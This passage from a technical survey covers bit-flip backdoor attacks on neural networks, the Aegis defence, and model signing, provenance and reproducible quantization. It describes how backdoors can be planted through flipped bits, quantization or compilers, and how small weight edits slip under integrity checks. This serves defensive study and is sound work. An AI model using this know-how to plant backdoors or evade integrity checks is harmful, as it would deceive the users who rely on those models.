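Another approach restricts weights to −1 and +1, so that a flip can't make a weight very large. It also shrinks the model, which limits an attacker who can flip only one bit per page. ResNet-32 then fills only 65 pages, and Tol and colleagues found that 65 flips were too few for their backdoor. But Wang and colleagues found that such a model can be easier to attack if the attacker can flip several bits in one page. In one comparison, TBT needed 50 flips instead of 206 for similar success.

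Wang and colleagues' Aegis defends image classifiers by making it harder to predict which layers will decide the label. It adds small classifiers after the hidden layers. For each image, the program picks a few of them at random and stops at the first that is confident enough. Suppose it picks those after layers 4, 9 and 12, and requires 95% confidence. If the first is 80% confident and the second 97%, the classifier after layer 9 gives the label, and flips in later layers have no effect on it. Wang and colleagues also train the added classifiers on the outputs of a deliberately damaged copy of the model.

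Aegis lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in all eight combinations of network and dataset. VGG16 grew from 58.3 to 65.6 MB, but the much smaller ResNet32 more than tripled in size, from 1.9 to 6.1 MB. Inference took 46% to 59% of the original time, because many images no longer pass through the whole network. With up to 50 simulated flips, TBT succeeded 64% to 100% of the time without the defence and 10% to 36% with it. In the physical test with ten flips, the defence reduced the success rate from 77.8% to 2.0%.

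Wang and colleagues also attacked Aegis with full knowledge of how it works, optimising the flips against all the added classifiers at once. TBT then succeeded up to 58.1% of the time and ProFlip up to 43.6%, again with at most 50 flips. Aegis therefore makes a backdoor less reliable, but one is still possible.

Aegis's random exits may also be less random than they look. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that on handwritten digits, the defended networks tended to stop at early layers because even the first classifiers were confident, so an attacker might concentrate on those layers. The study was a student project and didn't test such an attack. It also found that training the added classifiers on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images protected them against ProFlip better than Aegis's own training in all four comparisons. Neither study tested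 32-bit weights, the kind that OneFlip targets.

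## What signatures and integrity checks can establish

A program that looks for flipped bits compares the running weights with a reference copy, so the user also has to know that the reference is genuine. Signatures and related checks can help with this, but people often run together three different claims about a model file:

1. Nobody has changed this file since a particular person or company signed it.
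2. That tool produced this file from that checkpoint.
3. This model behaves well.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, separates claims about integrity, provenance and other properties. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for another. A quantized file can match what its uploader signed without coming from the checkpoint named on its label. Even if it was made from that checkpoint with a non-malicious tool, it can still have an active backdoor.

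### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one stored weight from 7 to 6 gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to stop anyone from constructing a second file with the same hash.

A hash published next to a file is little use if an attacker can replace both. The publisher therefore signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The user still has to decide whose signature to accept, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key. IBM's *Signature verification* page, for example, gives the IBM identity that signatures on its Granite models must carry.

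The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains OMS, a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Signers can use ordinary keys or Sigstore, a set of tools that ties a signature to an existing online account and records it in a public log. According to Google (2025), the log lets anyone audit signatures on malicious files.

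A signature has to cover everything that affects the model's answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while treating templates and configuration files as editable. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents this. A hash of a whole GGUF file covers both the template and the weights.

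### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its verification example is a pruned model in ONNX format, so the signature covers the model after pruning and conversion. When a publisher converts a model itself, users don't have to trust a separate volunteer to do it.

Other platforms have adopted signing less fully. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, signed models automatically with the uploader's identity. IBM still calls its model signing experimental. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how users can sign the changes they upload, but signing is optional, since "no signing status" is a permitted result.

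CoSAI's industry guidance says that producers must sign every model they make, including quantized versions, and that users must check the signatures, but it does not compel model hubs to comply. In *Signing the Future*, an OpenSSF interview from July 2026, the head of the group behind OMS said that model hubs and software frameworks still needed to adopt it. Frameworks such as PyTorch might eventually refuse to load a model with an invalid signature, and programs such as Ollama could check the models they download.

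Companies that serve models to customers usually start new copies automatically, so a manual check is easy to skip. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that enforcement at the download stage is still manual and proposes automating it in KServe, a widely used serving platform. The check need not add much delay, since computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards.

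### Linking a quantized file to its checkpoint

A volunteer's signature on a quantized file shows who made it but not what they made it from. A dishonest volunteer can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. Users often have little other evidence that a file is safe, and Fogel and colleagues note that users treat high download counts as an informal sign of safety.

Build provenance adds a signed record of how the file was made. Under SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, the record includes the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The record is still only the builder's claim, and the builder could lie, but it is specific enough for others to test.

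Even such statements are at an early stage for models. OpenSSF plans to let version 2 of OMS hold many statements about a model in one file, including a statement that it is a quantized version of another model. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, describes a chain of signed statements from training data to the model's outputs. Liu and Tsai examined the draft and several existing schemes and found that none required a record of the importance matrix, or a record of the build environment detailed enough for someone else to recreate that environment.

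A stronger check is to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes of the two files. If they match, the user no longer has to trust the volunteer for that step. Software developers already check builds this way on a large scale. In one release of the Debian operating system, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of packages exactly.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. The source weights and any importance matrix appeared to be available for 148 of them, but GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type or other details of the quantization tool's build. Only 19 model descriptions named the release of llama.cpp, the open-source program used to quantize the model.

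### Why honest conversions differ

The missing details matter because honest conversions can produce different files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files, two for each of four Qwen models, released by a publisher who discloses more than most. The published information was enough to reproduce only one. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight rebuilt files exactly matched the published ones on an ordinary PC processor.

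One missing detail was the quantization recipe, since the label Q4_K_M doesn't specify which tables of weights a publisher has kept at higher precision. For one small model, the full recipes reproduced all 23 published versions, while the named types alone reproduced none.

The other was how the quantization tool had been compiled. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The fused version subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0001. When a GGUF quantizer is choosing between two nearly equal scales, such a difference can change which one it picks and therefore the stored weights.

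Turning off this fusing made the results identical for all four quantization types in a test on two kinds of processor. The model's error in predicting text rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. But llama.cpp left fusing on by default, and a proposal to change this was still open in September 2026. The setting also can't make every old file reproducible. The one unmatched file came from an older release that tailored the tool to the machine that built it, and none of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it.

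Recomputing an importance matrix from the same text can also give a different result. When Liu and Tsai did this, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were typically about 0.0055%, but they changed 141 of the model's 335 tables after quantization. The publisher therefore has to supply the original matrix for others to reproduce the quantized model exactly. Even an exact match doesn't show that the matrix was a good choice, so a model quantized using harmful sample data would still pass the check.

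### Near matches and spot checks

Accepting a near match would avoid these difficulties but could let an attacker hide small changes. Two untampered builds of one 1.5-billion-weight model differed in 0.22% of the weights. A statistical test that allowed for the known differences between builds could miss changes to about 2 million weights if the attacker spread them evenly and moved each weight by only one quantization step.

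A targeted attacker can alter a model's output by changing a small fraction of its weights. Liu and Tsai edited the weights for a single output token, keeping every change below the integrity check's threshold, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This was a harmless demonstration, not a backdoor, but it shows that small differences can matter. Their proposed protocol therefore accepts only exact matches.

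Checking random parts of the file works better when the attacker has changed many parts. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker has altered 100, recomputing about 810,000 at random, or 3% of the total, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered only one, the user must recompute 95% of the file for the same chance. The user would normally also have to download the whole checkpoint to confirm that the inputs were genuine.

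### Hardware attestation

Some conversions may never be practical to repeat exactly. Liu and Tsai suggest that GPTQ and AWQ, which often run on graphics processors, may need hardware attestation, but they did not test this. Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement about what ran.

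*Kettle* (2026) describes this approach for building software. The hardware signs evidence of the build environment, inputs and outputs, and the user checks that evidence instead of repeating the build. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the certificate links a particular program to the hashes of the source code and build configuration that produced it. A similar certificate could link a quantized model to its original checkpoint.

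The user then has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. The certificate also doesn't show that the tool was safe, because a protected environment can run a malicious quantizer as correctly as a good one. *Attestable Audit* therefore requires the builder to be open source and reproducible, or at least available as a public binary, but someone still has to inspect it.

### Which check stops which attacker

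| Attacker | Check that can expose the attack | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint publisher | None of these | A dormant backdoor in the signed checkpoint |
| Adapter publisher | None of these | A dormant backdoor in the signed adapter |
| Quantization service or tool | An exact repeat with a trusted tool, or attestation that a trusted tool ran | A harmful choice of sample data |
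| Repackager | The original publisher's signature, or an exact repeat if the repackager also quantized the model | Edits to parts that the check leaves out |
| Compiler supplier | Recompilation with a trusted compiler | A backdoor shared by both compilers |
| Tenant of the same machine | None at download or loading | Bit flips after the check |

**Publishers of checkpoints and adapters.** Google says its signing approach guarantees a trustworthy model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A publisher can plant a dormant backdoor in a checkpoint and still sign it. In the GGUF attack by Egashira and colleagues, an honest volunteer then activates the backdoor by quantizing the checkpoint. Anyone who repeats the quantization gets the same malicious file, so all the records and hashes can be correct. A publisher can also sign a malicious adapter, although a signature would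 expose changes someone else made to a genuine one.

Signatures can still help after someone discovers such an attack. If repeating the quantization from the signed checkpoint produces a file identical to the misbehaving one, the publisher can't blame a tampered quantization tool. Ordinary quantization damage or a harmful importance matrix could still explain the behaviour, so the match is evidence about its source but doesn't prove intent.

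Publishers can also sign test results, but a signed safety score for the full-precision model doesn't cover its 4-bit version.

**Quantization tools.** Checking a quantization package's signature against the expected publisher would expose a malicious package with a lookalike name. ONNX, for example, publishes signed evidence that its own automated system built its software releases. The signature covers the converter but not the models people make with it, so it wouldn't expose a dishonest service that claims to run the official tool. Repeating the conversion exactly and comparing the results could expose such a service.

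If a repackager supplies a file as an unmodified copy, checking it against the publisher's signature reveals any edit. A newly quantized file can't match that signature, so the user has to repeat the quantization exactly and compare the two files. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because the tool writes local file paths into the rest of a GGUF file. That comparison would have missed a backdoor in the chat template, so the user has to check the template separately.

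**Compiler suppliers.** Recompiling the clean model can expose a backdoor that the first compiler added. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) says an exact comparison requires the full set of build tools, a build environment that always gives the same result, and about as much computing power as the original build. The second copy of the compiler must also be clean. Childress and colleagues trace this danger to a compiler Trojan described by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. The outputs will match if both copies contain the same Trojan, or if an honest compiler activates a backdoor that the publisher prepared, as in DcL-BD.

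CoSAI recommends checking a model immediately before loading it, which leaves less time for someone to alter the file. But Kliukovkin points out that a check at start-up can miss changes that another program in the same deployment makes to the files later. If only the model server restarts, it may reuse those files without another check. A Rowhammer attack can alter the weights after they are loaded into memory, where only error correction or checks on the running weights could detect it.
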